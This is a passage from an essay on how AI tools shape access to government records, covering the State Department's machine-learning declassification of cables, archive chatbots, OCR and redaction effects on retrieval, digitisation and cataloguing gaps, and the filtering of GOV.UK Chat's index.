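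Data scientists trained the model on decisions reviewers made in 2020 and 2021 about Confidential and Secret cables from 1995 and 1996. The model learned which features of a cable tended to go with release or withholding. It then scored each new cable from 0 (most like the cables reviewers released) to 1 (most like those they withheld).

In the main test, the model recommended releasing cables that scored below 0.01 and keeping those above 0.90 secret. The rest went to a person. The lower threshold is very strict because a mistaken release cannot be undone. Raising it would save more labour but release more secrets.

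The test used cables from 1997 that people had already reviewed, so the team could compare the model's decisions with the reviewers'. The State Department's *Piloting Machine Learning for Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Requests* (2023) gives most of the numbers below. The two approximate ones follow from its statement that 3.47 per cent of all the cables were exempt.

| Model's recommendation | Cables | Reviewers released | Reviewers withheld |
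|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 48,707 | 48,361 | 346 |
| None (sent to a person) | 28,433 | about 26,790 | about 1,640 |
| Withhold | 883 | 164 | 719 |

Where the model made a recommendation, it agreed with the reviewers 98.97 per cent of the time. A high rate is easy to reach because reviewers release almost everything. Releasing all 49,590 of those cables would have matched the reviewers' decisions on 97.9 per cent of them. The model did improve on that, roughly halving the number of disagreements from 1,065 to 510. But it recommended releasing about one in eight of all the cables that the reviewers had withheld, and the reviewers had released nearly one in five of the cables it recommended withholding.

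Published accounts differ on which year's cables came first. Doubleday (2023), in *State Department declassifies diplomatic cables using AI assistant*, described newly published cables from late 1997. The Partnership for Public Service's *Leadership program inspires an AI revolution at the State Department* credits the department's pilot projects with declassifying more than 78,000 cables, about the size of the 1997 test set. But people reviewed the cables in that test set in 2022, before the model was ready. The model's first live review covered cables from 1998, although the department published the 1997 ones first.

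For the 1998 review, staff read a sample of that year's cables and retrained the model on the results, to allow for new topics and current sensitivities. The model then scored all 121,536 cables in 20 minutes. It recommended releasing 72,891 and withholding 1,427, and left 47,218 for people to decide.

*Automating Declassification and FOIA Requests* (Stehle, Gersch and colleagues, 2024) describes two rounds of human checks. In the first, reviewers agreed with 99.9 per cent of a sample of the recommended releases and 86.9 per cent of the recommended withholdings. The team then retrained the model again, which cut the undecided share from 39 per cent of cables to 8 per cent. In the second round, reviewers agreed with 99.5 per cent of the releases but only 58.1 per cent of the withholdings. They read every cable that the model would have withheld, every undecided one and a sample of the rest.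 This came to about a fifth of the cables, and the department declassified 98 per cent of them as far as its own information was concerned.

By the second round, the model was recommending release for about 110,000 cables, so even 0.5 per cent disagreement matters. If the sample was representative, reviewers would have withheld about 550 of those cables, most of which they never read.

By June 2024, the model had reviewed 450,000 cables, according to the State Department's *AI Pilot Results* (2024). According to its March 2025 report, the department used the model on cables from 1999 during 2024 and was exploring its use on other kinds of record. Publication was well behind review, as the department was still putting the 1997 cables online. Outsiders then lost one way of following the programme when a committee of outside historians, which the department had regularly briefed on its declassification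 work, cancelled its September and December 2025 meetings (PRIA, *State Department Ditches History Committee Meetings for 2025*, 2025).

### Would the model repeat old secrecy?

A model that learns from past decisions may also learn the mistakes in them. If reviewers in 2020 were too cautious with gossip about a foreign king, for example, a model trained on their work will give similar cables high scores. Eric Stein, the official who proposed the project, acknowledged in OGIS's *FOIA Advisory Committee Meeting* (2023) that the team had assumed the earlier human reviews were perfect, "which is of course a risk because nothing's perfect".

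The department's agreement rates cannot show whether this happened, because they measure how closely the model matches the reviewers. If both withhold too much in the same way, the rate goes up. Having a person check every withholding guards well against the model's own errors, but less well against habits it learned from those same reviewers.

Agreement was low in the second round of checks, with reviewers wanting to release about 170 of the 405 cables that the model would have withheld. Stehle and colleagues put this down to reviewers misinterpreting the guidance, and the department fixed it by reminding them of the policy. The department may well have been right about what the policy required, but it sided with the model, which was trained on older decisions and leaned more towards secrecy than the reviewers did. To find out whether the secrecy was justified, it could give a sample of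 withheld cables to people outside the office, such as the interagency panel that already hears declassification appeals.

The main reply to this criticism is that people cannot read everything. Charlston puts the department's capacity at about eight million pages a year, or just over a terabyte of data. The Obama presidential library holds 250 terabytes. If only a tenth of that needed the department's review, the work would take more than 20 years, even if the department reviewed nothing else.

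I find no way around the arithmetic, but it supports using software rather than this particular way of training it.

A current language model could read the official guidance alongside each cable and give a reason for its recommendation, which a person could challenge. Any vagueness in the guidance would still affect its recommendations. Models trained on past decisions can also expose excessive secrecy. Columbia University's History Lab trained one to predict, with 93 per cent accuracy, whether a document was secret, and uses such predictions to look for documents that officials kept secret unnecessarily.

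Under the executive order, a cable should lose its secrecy at 25 years even if nobody has read it, so a department that falls behind ought to become more open. Stehle and colleagues list missing the year-end deadline as a national security risk. The model therefore helps the department keep some secrets as well as release old cables faster.

### StateChat

None of these secret cables can go into StateChat, the State Department's staff assistant. Nextgov/FCW's *State department releases playbook for generative AI* describes it as a chatbot for sensitive but unclassified information. The department launched it in 2024, and staff at 98 per cent of American diplomatic posts now use it, according to MeriTalk. A federal technology modernisation fund put $18.2 million into the department's generative AI work.

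StateChat draws on the Foreign Affairs Manual, which contains mostly rules and procedures and which the department publishes online. A diplomat who asks about records policy may therefore get an answer from text that any citizen could look up. Past cables would be a much richer source, since staff wrote an average of 6,300 a day in 2023. The Technology Modernization Fund's *How the State Department Is Putting Generative AI to Work* describes the assistant as helping staff draft new cables and does not mention searching old ones. If the department added such a search, StateChat's security limit would restrict it to unclassified cables.

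The training data behind StateChat also changed in March 2026, for a reason unrelated to records. Nextgov/FCW's *State offloads Claude as underpinning model in flagship StateChat* (2026) reported that the department replaced Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 because President Trump had directed agencies to stop using Anthropic's tools. GPT-4.1's training data ended in May 2024, 13 months earlier than Claude's, according to Defense One (2026).

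The missing 13 months should have little effect on answers drawn from retrieved pages of the manual. But staff also ask a chatbot general questions, which the model answers from its training. The Assad government in Syria fell in December 2024, during those months. A diplomat who asked about Syria without supplying a recent document might have received a fluent answer that treated Assad as still in power.

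### The same question from two people

Anyone interested in American foreign policy might instead use the archive assistant run by History Lab, a university project whose documents come from the government. *History Lab AI*, by Connelly, Hicks and Chimicles, describes a collection of more than five million declassified documents, or 18 million pages. The collection includes State Department cables from 1973 to 1979, CIA records from 1941 to 2005 and the president's daily intelligence briefings from 1946 to 1977. The assistant uses RAG. In its pilot, about 300 people held 800 conversations with it, containing more than 3,600 messages, so it was still a small experiment compared with StateChat.

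Suppose that in 1975 an embassy warned that a friendly government was about to devalue its currency, and the State Department later released the cable with one name removed. A student who asks History Lab's assistant about the devaluation may get an answer based on that cable. A diplomat who asks StateChat may get a worse answer, based only on the model's general knowledge of the period, even though the diplomat's own department wrote the cable. An official with the right clearance, searching a secret network, could read the full cable and learn who had tipped off the embassy.

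Two people can also get different answers from the same assistant, because developers can label each chunk with who may read it. When someone asks a question, the software removes the chunks that person may not see and ranks only the rest, so the forbidden text never reaches the model. Instructing the model not to reveal certain passages would be much less secure, because users can often get a model to reveal its prompt. But filtering also leaves the model with no indication that anything was removed. Unless developers add a notice, a junior official will get a confidently worded answer with good citations and no sign that a senior colleague would have received a different one.

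Labelling individual chunks does not protect information that is secret only in combination. The executive order allows officials to classify a compilation of public items if the combination reveals something new. An assistant that summarises 20 harmless documents about a base's fuel deliveries could produce a paragraph that an official would have marked Secret.

### Why released files are a skewed sample

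An assistant that searches only released files works from a sample that officials chose partly by sensitivity. Every record on a subject can be missing even when the overall release rate is high. The State Department released 98 per cent of its 1998 cables. If an embassy sent 1,000 cables in a year and the department withheld only the 20 about secret peace talks, the release rate would also be 98 per cent. Someone who asked an assistant about that year would have plenty of documents to read and might reasonably conclude that no talks took place.

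High-level and highly classified records are the least likely to be available. The State Department's model was trained only on Confidential and Secret cables, and History Lab has no Top Secret cables. In *Can We Finally See Those Records?*, a review of the automatic declassification programme, David observed that relatively few high-level records had reached the public. An archive assistant may therefore be better at describing what an embassy reported than what the president decided in response.

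Some countries are also harder to study than others because agencies must still refer classified comments about royal families to the State Department, however old the comments are. This rule affects little of what was written about republics, but it could delay the release of much of what American diplomats wrote about the government of Saudi Arabia, where members of the royal family hold many of the main offices of state.

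The published volumes of FRUS have similar gaps. In 2024, the Office of the Historian published a volume on North Africa under President Reagan that covers Algeria, Morocco, Tunisia and Western Sahara, but its volume on Libya and Chad was still under review that December. An assistant that relied on FRUS would therefore have had far more material on American aid to Tunisia than on the 1986 bombing of Libya, one of the best-known military actions of Reagan's presidency.

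Public interest does not guarantee release either. In May 2026, the Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) was still calling for the release of records that the commission investigating the attacks of 11 September 2001 had wanted made public. The records are 17 interview transcripts made for the commission and a 7,000-word summary of what intelligence agencies had told the president about al-Qaeda in the three years before the attacks.

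### What a redaction looks like to a search engine

A person who opens a redacted page sees a black bar or a white box, often with a code for the exemption. A retrieval system works from text, and the software that converts a scanned page into text may turn the bar into a few stray characters or skip it. The embedding model then computes the chunk's vector from the words that remain.

When reviewers remove a person's name, a search for that name has less to match. Suppose the original sentence was "General Ortega asked the embassy for fuel" and the released version omits "General Ortega". A question about fuel may still find the chunk, but a question about Ortega probably won't unless his name appears nearby. When reviewers remove almost everything, the chunk may contain little more than a date, an embassy's name and a row of exemption codes, and will rank below nearly any ordinary paragraph.

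Missing words can also change the meaning of a passage. For example, a record might read, "The minister did not order the arrests but approved them the next day." If a reviewer removes everything after "arrests" and the conversion software ignores the gap, the index will contain an apparently complete statement that the minister did not order the arrests. A model could quote it accurately and still mislead the reader. A historian looking at the original page would see the black bar and know that the sentence continued.

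Editors can avoid this by marking the gap in words. FRUS prints bracketed notes, such as "1 line not declassified", where text is missing. These notes remain in the text after conversion, so an assistant's answer can mention the removal if the model receives them. When the State Department removes a whole file, the National Archives wants it to insert a withdrawal sheet so that researchers know what to request. British colonial officials, by contrast, used their dummy files to hide removals. A withdrawal sheet helps an assistant's users only if someone scans it and indexes it with the remaining files.

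## Digitisation and cataloguing: which records can be found

An archive assistant searches text, so it cannot read a paper file, even one that anyone may order in a public reading room. Someone first has to photograph the pages, and software has to convert the images to text. Until then, the assistant can find the file only through its catalogue entry, which may describe hundreds of boxes in a few lines. Most records in the American and British national archives can still be found only this way.

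### How much is online

On 8 April 2026, the US National Archives had 500,406,333 digitised pages in its online catalogue, about 3.7 per cent of the 13.5 billion pieces of paper in its stores. The National Archives' *Record Group Explorer*, a web page that compares collections, gives the share of textual pages as 3.78 per cent for the same month. Both percentages are approximate because the archive estimates its total number of pages from the volume of its records, at 2,500 pages per cubic foot.

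Britain's National Archives says people can view online or download around 7 per cent of its records. This figure counts records rather than pages, and a record may be one index card or a thick file, so it doesn't show that Britain is ahead.

The US National Archives aimed to digitise 500 million pages by September 2026 and reached that target about five months early. Its *FY 2027 Annual Performance Plan* sets the next target at a total of 750 million pages by September 2030, which would be 5.6 per cent of the paper the archive holds now. At that pace of 62.5 million pages a year, digitising the rest would take about two centuries, even if agencies sent no more paper.

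### Choosing what to scan

People use records far more once they are online. The UK National Archives' *Annual report and accounts 2025-26* (2026) records 498,657 original records delivered to readers on site in the year to March 2026 and 342 million electronic ones delivered to users online, nearly 700 times as many. An archive with a small budget can therefore help the most people by first digitising the records they already ask for.

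Much of what people ask archives for concerns their own ancestors. Britain's National Archives has put many of its most popular records online. Companies such as Ancestry and Findmypast scanned some of these, including census returns, First World War soldiers' records and passenger lists, and they usually charge users to see them. In the United States, the National Archives credited such partners with more than 153 million pages in 2022. Its catalogue then held 205,039,338 (Tudico, 2022, *National Archives Tops 200 Million Digitized Pages in Online Catalog*), so partners had supplied about three-quarters. The National Archives' *Digitization Partnerships* describes Ancestry as having "a very clear focus on records of interest to genealogists".

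Archives have clear reasons to accept these offers. The US National Archives requested $414.7 million for the 2026 fiscal year, $59.5 million less than it received for 2025. Britain's archive made about 2.5 million images itself in 2025-26, while Ancestry has so far scanned more than 22 million from military service files alone. But companies need customers, so they have more reason to digitise a passenger list, which has a potential customer for every name on it, than a file on the price of school milk, which may interest only a few historians.

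The US National Archives says its partners must scan whole series or large segments rather than pick out the best documents, and that it eventually gets copies of the images. Under the terms described in its *Ancestry.com Partnership Agreement for public comment* (2015), it waited five years before adding Ancestry's scans to its own catalogue, though visitors to its research rooms could see them free. During such an embargo, an assistant built on the public catalogue lacks pages that Ancestry subscribers can already read at home. A 2024 agreement with Ancestry covers tens of millions more records, according to the National Archives (2024).

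Politicians can also give a subject priority. The performance plan puts records of high public interest and "executive and statutory priorities" first. In September 2025, for example, a presidential directive called for the release of government records about Amelia Earhart, the pilot who disappeared over the Pacific in 1937, and the archive set up an AI search tool to find them.

Copyright seldom protects what American officials wrote, and Britain licenses most of its officials' work freely, but letters to them from the public are harder to publish. In Britain, many unpublished works by people who died long ago remain in copyright until the end of 2039, so an archive that wants to put a file of petitions online may have to look for the writers' heirs or accept a legal risk. The papers' condition can also delay digitisation. A tray of uniform cards goes through a scanner quickly, but a conservator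 has to treat a mouldy or charred file first. The US National Archives has millions of military personnel files that were damaged in a 1973 fire near St Louis.

Digitising records that are slow and unprofitable to process depends on grants and patience. Between 1652 and 1815, the British seized about 500,000 papers from captured ships, including more than 160,000 undelivered letters. Britain's National Archives and the University of Oldenburg have allowed 20 years, from 2018 to 2037, to catalogue, conserve and digitise them. Ancestry's scanners could probably get through a year's share, about 25,000 papers, in a few days if the papers were in good order.

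Britain's National Archives plans to rely more on scanning to order and on letting readers digitise documents in its reading rooms. This could produce digital copies of many files that no company would pay to scan. It would still favour subjects whose researchers can pay for a scan or travel to London.

### From photograph to text

Optical character recognition (OCR) turns a picture of print into text, and handwritten text recognition does the same for handwriting. In a typical system, one neural network finds the lines on the page and another predicts the characters in each line. Developers then compare a sample of the output with a careful human transcription and calculate the character error rate:

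CER = (i + s + d) / n × 100

Here n is the number of characters, and i, s and d are the smallest numbers of insertions, substitutions and deletions that would make the two texts match.

The Dutch National Archives used handwriting-recognition software on seventeenth- and eighteenth-century papers of the Dutch East India Company. It reported character error rates of 5.3 per cent on one test set and 7.3 per cent on another sample, according to Luthra, Todorov and colleagues (2022). The share of words with errors is higher, because one wrong character makes the whole word wrong. If each character independently had a 5.3 per cent chance of error, a seven-letter word would be transcribed correctly with probability 0.947⁷, or about 68 per cent. Real errors cluster in faded and blotted passages, so most pages should have a higher share of correct words than this, and a few will be close to useless.

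Names are especially vulnerable to transcription errors. In one of the Company's wills, the software read "Agar lacobs", widow of "Sijmon Pas", where the corrected text has Agar Jacobs, widow of Sijmon Sas. Search by meaning can often handle a misspelt common word because the words around it point to the same subject, but the words around a surname don't show what it should be. Someone tracing the Sas family would probably miss this page, and an assistant that did retrieve it could name the wrong husband even while linking to the correct will.

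Zhang and colleagues measured this kind of damage in *OCR Hinders RAG* (2024). They collected 8,561 page images from seven fields, including law, finance and textbooks, and wrote 8,498 questions that the pages answer. They ran the same retrieval and question-answering systems on accurate transcriptions and on the output of several recognition programs. None of the programs' output worked as well as the accurate transcriptions. When the researchers deliberately added errors to clean text, wrong words and numbers harmed every system, while stray formatting, such as broken table markup, affected some much more than others.

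These were mostly modern documents. *MultiOCR-QA* (2025), by Piryani and colleagues, uses texts closer to those in an archive, with tens of thousands of questions about historical texts in English, French and German. Language models answered worse from raw machine-read passages than from corrected ones. But the researchers gave the models the passages, so the test leaves out cases where a search misses a garbled passage. Accuracy could therefore fall further in a working archive assistant.

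Handwriting recognition has improved quickly. In 2024, Humphries and colleagues tested general-purpose language models on English handwriting from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. The models got between 8.9 and 15.9 per cent of words wrong, fewer than specialised software did, and a second pass to correct the text cut the error rate to 3.5 per cent at best. By late 2025, Humphries was reporting error rates below 5 per cent from a single pass of Google's Gemini 3. For ordinary English handwriting, a bad transcription now largely means that nobody has paid to run a good model on the page. The newer errors can be harder to spot, though, because a language model that can't read a name tends to write a plausible one, where older software might have left nonsense.

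An archive can also hold the text of a record without supplying it to outside software. *Search Without Evidence*, published in the newsletter metaarchivist in June 2026, describes a test of the programming interface (API) through which such software searches the US catalogue. A search for "subscribed and sworn" returned 594,130 records. The phrase hardly ever occurs in a title or summary, so the catalogue was evidently matching text that OCR had extracted from the scanned pages. In a sample of 750 results, about 370 of them distinct records, the API returned titles, other catalogue data and links to the images, but never the extracted text.

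One result was an 1865 application for a pardon by J. D. Hammock of Georgia, a former Confederate. On the website, a panel beside the scan shows the machine-read text, including "this day personally appeared before me". The API's standard search returned the file without this text, so a developer who built an assistant on it would know that the file matched but would have no passage to give the model. The developer could download the images and run OCR again, but that would be expensive for millions of pages. Another route may provide the text, since the test covered only the standard search. If not, the archive could fix the problem by adding one field to its results, which I think would be one of the cheapest ways to make so many records usable.

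### Filed under the office that made them

The great majority of records have no machine-readable text, so finding them depends on how archivists have described them in the catalogue. Archivists group records by the office that created them. The US National Archives, for example, has numbered record groups, each usually for one bureau or agency, such as Record Group 29 for the Census Bureau. Archivists do this because a memo about a strike means something different in the labour department's files than in the secret police's, and sorting papers by subject would lose that difference.

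A reader looking for a person has to work out which office dealt with that person. Someone whose grandmother attended a federal boarding school for Native American children needs to know that the Bureau of Indian Affairs ran it. The grandmother's name may be on an attendance sheet in a box catalogued only as "school reports".

The share of American holdings with an online description rose from 19 per cent in 2003 to 95 per cent in 2016, according to the National Archives' *95%* (2016). Before that, most readers had to visit or write to the archive to learn what existed. But most of these descriptions cover a whole series, and few name anyone other than officials.

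More detailed cataloguing can make people easier to find in archives. Britain's National Archives has used a £1 million charitable grant for a three-year project on transatlantic slavery to add 4,800 descriptions of records from the Company of Merchants Trading to Africa, dated 1750 to 1820. The papers, which archivists call "miscellanea", include registers of enslaved people, legal testimonies and lists of slave ships. According to the archive's annual report, the project has uncovered new records of rebellions on board. The papers had been in public hands for about two centuries, so finding these records mostly required someone to read and list them.

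### Changing the words

The catalogue also keeps the vocabulary of the people who created it. American institutions once held people they called "feeble-minded", and the word remains in the titles of their files. A keyword search for "learning disability" will miss those files. Since the 2010s, many archivists have revised such language, a practice they often call reparative description, so that people can find records about their own families without having to search for an insulting term.

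Libraries across the United States use the Library of Congress's subject headings, and changes to them can become political. In 2014, students at Dartmouth College asked the library to stop using the heading "Illegal aliens". The library agreed in 2016, but Republicans in the House of Representatives tried to stop the change, and the library replaced the heading only in 2021, with "Noncitizens" and "Illegal immigration".

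Some historians object that revising catalogue descriptions can erase evidence of the language the state used, and the case of Carrie Buck supports them. Virginia sterilised her in 1927 as "feeble-minded", after the Supreme Court upheld its law. The legal historian Paul Lombardo later found nothing in her school reports to suggest any disability. If an archivist replaced the old term with "woman with an intellectual disability", the entry would be more polite but false, because the label was an accusation that officials used to have her sterilised.

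This is a reason not to replace words, but archivists can usually add new ones. They can keep the original title, in quotation marks and with its date, and add a modern subject term with a note on who added the term. Britain's National Archives took a similar approach when it put almost 1,000 files on the Northern Ireland conflict online. Its *Accessing the digitised Northern Ireland Troubles records* explains that a new subject tag, "Troubles", connects files that different departments created.

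Developers of an assistant have to index both the old title and the modern term. If they leave out the old title, a historian of eugenics who searches for the official phrase may find nothing. The model may use "feeble-minded" as a plain description of someone if they leave out the modern term.

### People without names in Dutch wills

The same problem is worse in an index of names, because an archivist decides whose names to include. The Dutch National Archives holds about 10,000 wills of East India Company employees, in 51 bundles with 53,370 pages. Most come from the eighteenth century, and many from Batavia, now Jakarta, where enslaved people made up about half the population. Dutch archivists indexed the wills in the nineteenth century, but only under the names of European men who made them. They left out wives who made joint wills with their husbands, and everyone else mentioned in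 the text, including enslaved people, who appear as property but also as heirs, partners and creditors.

In *Unsilencing Colonial Archives via Automated Entity Recognition*, Luthra and colleagues tried to train software to find these people. Annotators who could read old Dutch made 68,429 annotations on 2,193 pages, about 4 per cent of the collection. Of these annotations, 32,203 marked a person, place, organisation or proper name, and the rest recorded attributes, such as a person's gender, legal status and role in the will.

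Ordinary software for this task looks for names, so it would skip a man who appears only as "the male slave who was released with 300" rijksdaalders. The researchers therefore labelled the whole phrase as a person and gave any name in it a separate label. Annotators also used what a document had already said about a person. In one will, a bookkeeper frees two enslaved people, Poedak and Bermoela, if they become Christians. A later passage mentions Poedak with no word for slavery, but the annotators still marked Poedak as enslaved.

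The researchers marked a person's gender or status as "unspecified" if the text gave no clear sign of it. Gender was unspecified in about half of the 11,715 mentions of people. The researchers marked 885 mentions as referring to enslaved people and 154 as referring to free or freed people. They did not record people's origins, because this would have raised difficult questions about how the wills portrayed ethnicity. Those portrayals were often wrong and of little help in a modern index.

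They then trained models on 70 per cent of the pages, used 10 per cent to choose among versions and tested them on the remaining 20 per cent. For people, places and organisations together, a typical result was a precision of 0.71, meaning that 71 per cent of what the model marked was right, and a recall of 0.57, meaning that it found 57 per cent of what the annotators had marked. The usual combined score is

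F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

which gives 0.63. This generous version accepts any overlap with the correct passage. When the model had to find the exact beginning and end, the best score was 0.46. People found the boundaries difficult too, and their agreement with one another was only moderate until the researchers allowed a few characters' leeway.

These results are poor by today's standards, but they date from 2022 and came from a small language model. A current model could probably do much better from written instructions and a few examples. The Dutch GLOBALISE project has since worked at a much larger scale, publishing machine transcriptions of about five million pages of the Company's letters and reports. It has also been identifying the people, places and ships in them.

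Even the 2022 model, which missed more than 40 per cent of mentions, had an advantage over the old index, because the index left out nearly everyone except the men who made the wills. The model's errors would matter more if an archive presented its output as complete. A descendant who found no entry for an ancestor might then stop looking, even though there was a nearly even chance that the model had missed the mention.

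An archive assistant can now search the transcribed wills directly, without using the index. If someone asks in English whether enslaved people ever inherited money, a multilingual embedding model might find a clause about *lijfeigenen*, an old Dutch word for people in bondage. This greatly helps anyone who does not know the Company's vocabulary. But an assistant that reads only a handful of passages cannot count or list the enslaved people who inherited unless someone has marked every mention in advance.

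### Archie, then ArchiAI

The US National Archives is trying both approaches, though more slowly than it first announced. In October 2024, it said that ArchieAI, a pilot that would answer users' search queries, would open for public testing that December (National Archives, 2024). 404 Media's *'AI-Mazing Tech-Venture'* described it as a public chatbot. The outlet had obtained the chat log of a June 2024 staff presentation on AI tools, in which employees worried about using them in a profession devoted to recording history accurately.

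Sixteen months later, the plan looked more modest. The National Archives' *Inventory of NARA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use Cases*, updated in February 2026, lists the projects most relevant to finding records as follows.

| Project | Status in February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Tags and topics for about 2 million digital records, for museum visitors | In use |
| Search for records on Amelia Earhart's last flight | In use |
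| Search by meaning in the catalogue (ArchiAI) | Pilot |
| Automatic metadata and summaries for catalogue entries | Pilot |
| Automatic topics and names for digital objects | Pilot |
| Search by meaning in presidential e-mail | Pilot |
| Chat interface to archival documents | Planned, no date |

The archive had thus returned to something like a search engine and postponed the chatbot. This order was sensible because a search engine shows the records themselves, so a reader can notice an odd result that a chatbot's summary may hide. In the performance plan, the archive also promised AI search in 2026 for special pages of newly released records, which are smaller and easier to check than the whole catalogue.

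Search by meaning could make people missing from the catalogue much easier to find, but only if it has the text of the records that mention them. ArchiAI covers the online catalogue. For a page with good OCR, it could match a question about a schoolgirl with the attendance sheet that lists her. For the 96 per cent of pages that nobody has scanned, it can compare the question only with the archivist's description, so it cannot tell that she appears in a file described only as "school reports". Better search may therefore increase the advantage of family-history records, which have the most scans and often the best indexes.

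Automatic description could cover more of the records that have been scanned but barely catalogued. One of the pilots aims to create metadata for billions of objects, far more than archivists could describe by hand. A model told to list everyone in a document would probably include people a hurried cataloguer would leave out.

It could also spread old judgements, because a model may repeat words such as "subversive" from a 1950s police report or "unrest" from a colonial one. In 2024, the archive said that it "does not change the records within its holdings or interpret them", but summarising a record always involves interpreting it, because some things are left out. Human cataloguers do this too, but they work slowly and differ from one another, while one model with one set of instructions could write "subversive" on 100,000 entries in a night.

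Newsroom America's *Library of Congress Turns 20 Million Catalog Records Into AI Vectors* (October 2026) reports on a Library of Congress tool that suggests subject headings for new items. It finds the most similar of 20.3 million existing catalogue records and offers their headings for reuse. The library points out that the tool cannot make up a heading, as a generative model might, but it can still repeat a flawed one. Before 2021, such a tool would have offered "Illegal aliens" for every new book on the subject, and each time a cataloguer accepted it, the tool would have become more likely to suggest it again.

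The library's second experiment is better suited to old vocabulary. A language model uses a researcher's question to write an imaginary catalogue record for the ideal book, with a title, summary and subject headings. Software then searches for real records that resemble it. The model supplies the cataloguers' terms, so the researcher doesn't need to know them. The imaginary record never enters the catalogue, so a bad guess by the model affects only that search.

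A generated description stays in the catalogue and other websites copy it, so an assistant may retrieve it much later as though an archivist had written it. Archives can limit the harm by storing the model's name, the date and the model's instructions with each entry, and by having people check samples from the records of groups that earlier catalogues neglected. The stored details let staff find and replace all of a model's entries when a better model arrives or someone notices that the old one repeatedly used inappropriate terms for people.

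## Choosing, filtering and updating the index

A record can be public, digital and well described and still be missing from an assistant, because developers choose which documents go into the index. GOV.UK Chat is a clear example. Secrecy and lack of scanning keep almost nothing out of it, but its developers leave out most of the site's pages. They have also put much of their technical documentation online, and the government publishes a standard form about the tool, as it does for many of the algorithms it uses.

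### From 700,000 pages to 100,000

In that form, dated 7 October 2025, the Government Digital Service says GOV.UK has over 700,000 pages, of which about 100,000 remain after filtering. Software then splits those pages into roughly 700,000 chunks, about seven per page. The chunk count matches the site's page count only by coincidence, but someone skimming the form could easily conclude that the chatbot searches the whole site.

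The filter's main purpose is to keep out personal data, which departments sometimes have to publish by law. It uses metadata, such as a page's document type, to drop whole documents of types likely to contain personal details. Its secondary purpose is to remove content "deemed unsuitable for use with a chatbot-type system", a phrase the form does not define.

The team also entered "N/A" in the form's field for how complete and representative the data is. They may have thought the question was about training data, and they did not train a model. But the question matters here too, because the assistant answers only from its index. The team mentions a detailed paper on the filtering method, which analyses how well the method works. The form doesn't link to this paper, so a member of the public would probably have to ask for it.

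In the chatbot's privacy notice, also from October 2025, the Government Digital Service says the chatbot needs "most of the data GOV.UK has" to give the most accurate answers, but the index holds about one page in seven. Those pages might still cover most of what people ask about, since a few popular guides probably answer more questions than thousands of obscure notices, but nobody can tell from the page count.

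Published figures for the size of the site also differ. *Message Queue consumption*, part of the developers' documentation, gives close to a million live documents in July 2024, while UKAuthority's *GDS works on generative AI bot for GOV.UK* gives around 800,000 pages. The two figures probably count different things, since the first came from the publishing database, which includes items that few people would consider pages. *Which documents to index* (2023), written for the site's ordinary search engine, lists some items that the search engine omits, such as documents in other languages and parts of larger documents that have no web address of their own.

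In May 2026, the Government Digital Service described the chatbot as covering guidance "across hundreds of thousands of pages", which is more than the earlier figure of 100,000. It is unclear whether the index had grown considerably since October or the description referred to the site before filtering. The earlier figure is more specific and refers directly to the database that the chatbot searches.

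### Whose pages are missing

The form does not name the document types that the filter removes. According to *Which GOV.UK Content is used in Chat Search?*, a configuration file lists the types that the chatbot does use, and a developer can print a simpler list "for stakeholders who struggle with schemas" (the templates for each kind of page). The team made most of its code public in 2025, but few citizens would think to look for the list there.

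Page counts from the site's search index narrow the possibilities. The table lists seven types of page that often name people or record disputes, and includes detailed guides for comparison.

| Type of page | Pages | Typical contents |
|---|---|---|
| Employment tribunal decisions | 135,780 | Workers' claims against employers |
| Residential property tribunal decisions | 19,232 | Disputes over rents and building safety |
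| Freedom of information releases | 12,196 | Replies to requests from the public |
| Other official decisions | 11,551 | Teacher misconduct findings, revoked licences |
| Detailed guides | 10,113 | Guidance |
| Upper Tribunal administrative appeals | 2,094 | Appeals over benefits |
| Tax tribunal decisions | 1,466 | Disputes with the tax office |
| Asylum support decisions | 100 | Appeals against the Home Office |

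There are more employment tribunal decisions than pages in the chatbot's whole index. If the index is still about the size it was in October 2025, it can't contain them all, and because the filter drops whole types of page, it very probably contains none. We can't tell from the page counts whether the filter also drops the smaller types.

The seven types that often name people or record disputes total about 182,000 pages. Even if the filter removed all of them, they would make up only about 30 per cent of the 600,000 pages missing from the index. The rest must be other types, perhaps press releases, statistics, old consultations and pages in other languages. Leaving out a press release from 2014 probably does little harm, so the types of page missing are a better guide to the damage than the total.

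The employment decisions would have shown what happens when people take their employers to court. Recent ones include claims against an NHS trust, a chief constable and the Secretary of State for Justice. In the benefit appeals, claimants argue that a lower tribunal made a legal mistake in deciding their dispute with the Department for Work and Pensions. One claimant in a 2026 case had already died. These decisions are among the few documents on GOV.UK that record a citizen's side of a dispute with the state in any detail. Freedom of information releases show what people wanted to know that a department had not already told them. Their subjects include chemtrails and the pass rates in an exam for immigration advisers.

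A privacy filter tends to remove records of disputes with the state, because they usually name somebody. It keeps guidance, which describes applicants in general and names nobody. This leaves more of the department's account than the claimant's in the index, even if the developers had no preference between them.

Filtering by type also removes pages that contain little personal data. For example, the listed asylum support cases identify people only by their initials, so a filter that excludes this type protects people whom the tribunal had already made hard to identify.

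Developers can remove single pages as well. *Excluding content from the index* explains that they add the page's identifier to a list and run a command that deletes its chunks. The list is in a private part of the code, where the team also keeps the chatbot's prompts. *Open sourcing GOV.UK Chat* (2025) says the prompts are secret because they would help people make the system misbehave. There is a good reason to hide the list too, because it could direct people to pages that include someone's personal details by mistake. But the team could publish how many pages are on the list, and why, without identifying them.

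### What complete guidance leaves out

If the index contained every page of guidance on GOV.UK, and every page was accurate, a woman who had just been refused Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit, could learn from it how to ask for a review and then how to appeal. She would also want to know whether an appeal was worth the months of stress. For years, claimants have won well over half of the appeals about this benefit that tribunals hear. That figure overstates the average refused applicant's chances, because people with strong cases are more likely to persist, but it would still help her decide.

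The government publishes this figure as a statistic rather than as guidance, often in a spreadsheet attached to a web page. The indexing software described in *Message Queue consumption* works on a page's HTML, its text and layout code. A number that appears only in an attached spreadsheet would therefore be missing from the index even if developers included every statistics page. Similarly, someone about to pay a visa fee can find the conditions and the price in the guidance, but probably not the Home Office's refusal rate for applicants from their country.

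Findings against a department are often on websites other than GOV.UK. In 2021, the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman found that the Department for Work and Pensions had been too slow to tell women born in the 1950s that their state pension age was rising. GOV.UK's guidance can give a woman her correct pension age without mentioning this finding. The report is on the ombudsman's own site, and the chatbot does not search external sites, including that of the Office for National Statistics. For the same reason, it cannot search the National Audit Office's report on Windrush.

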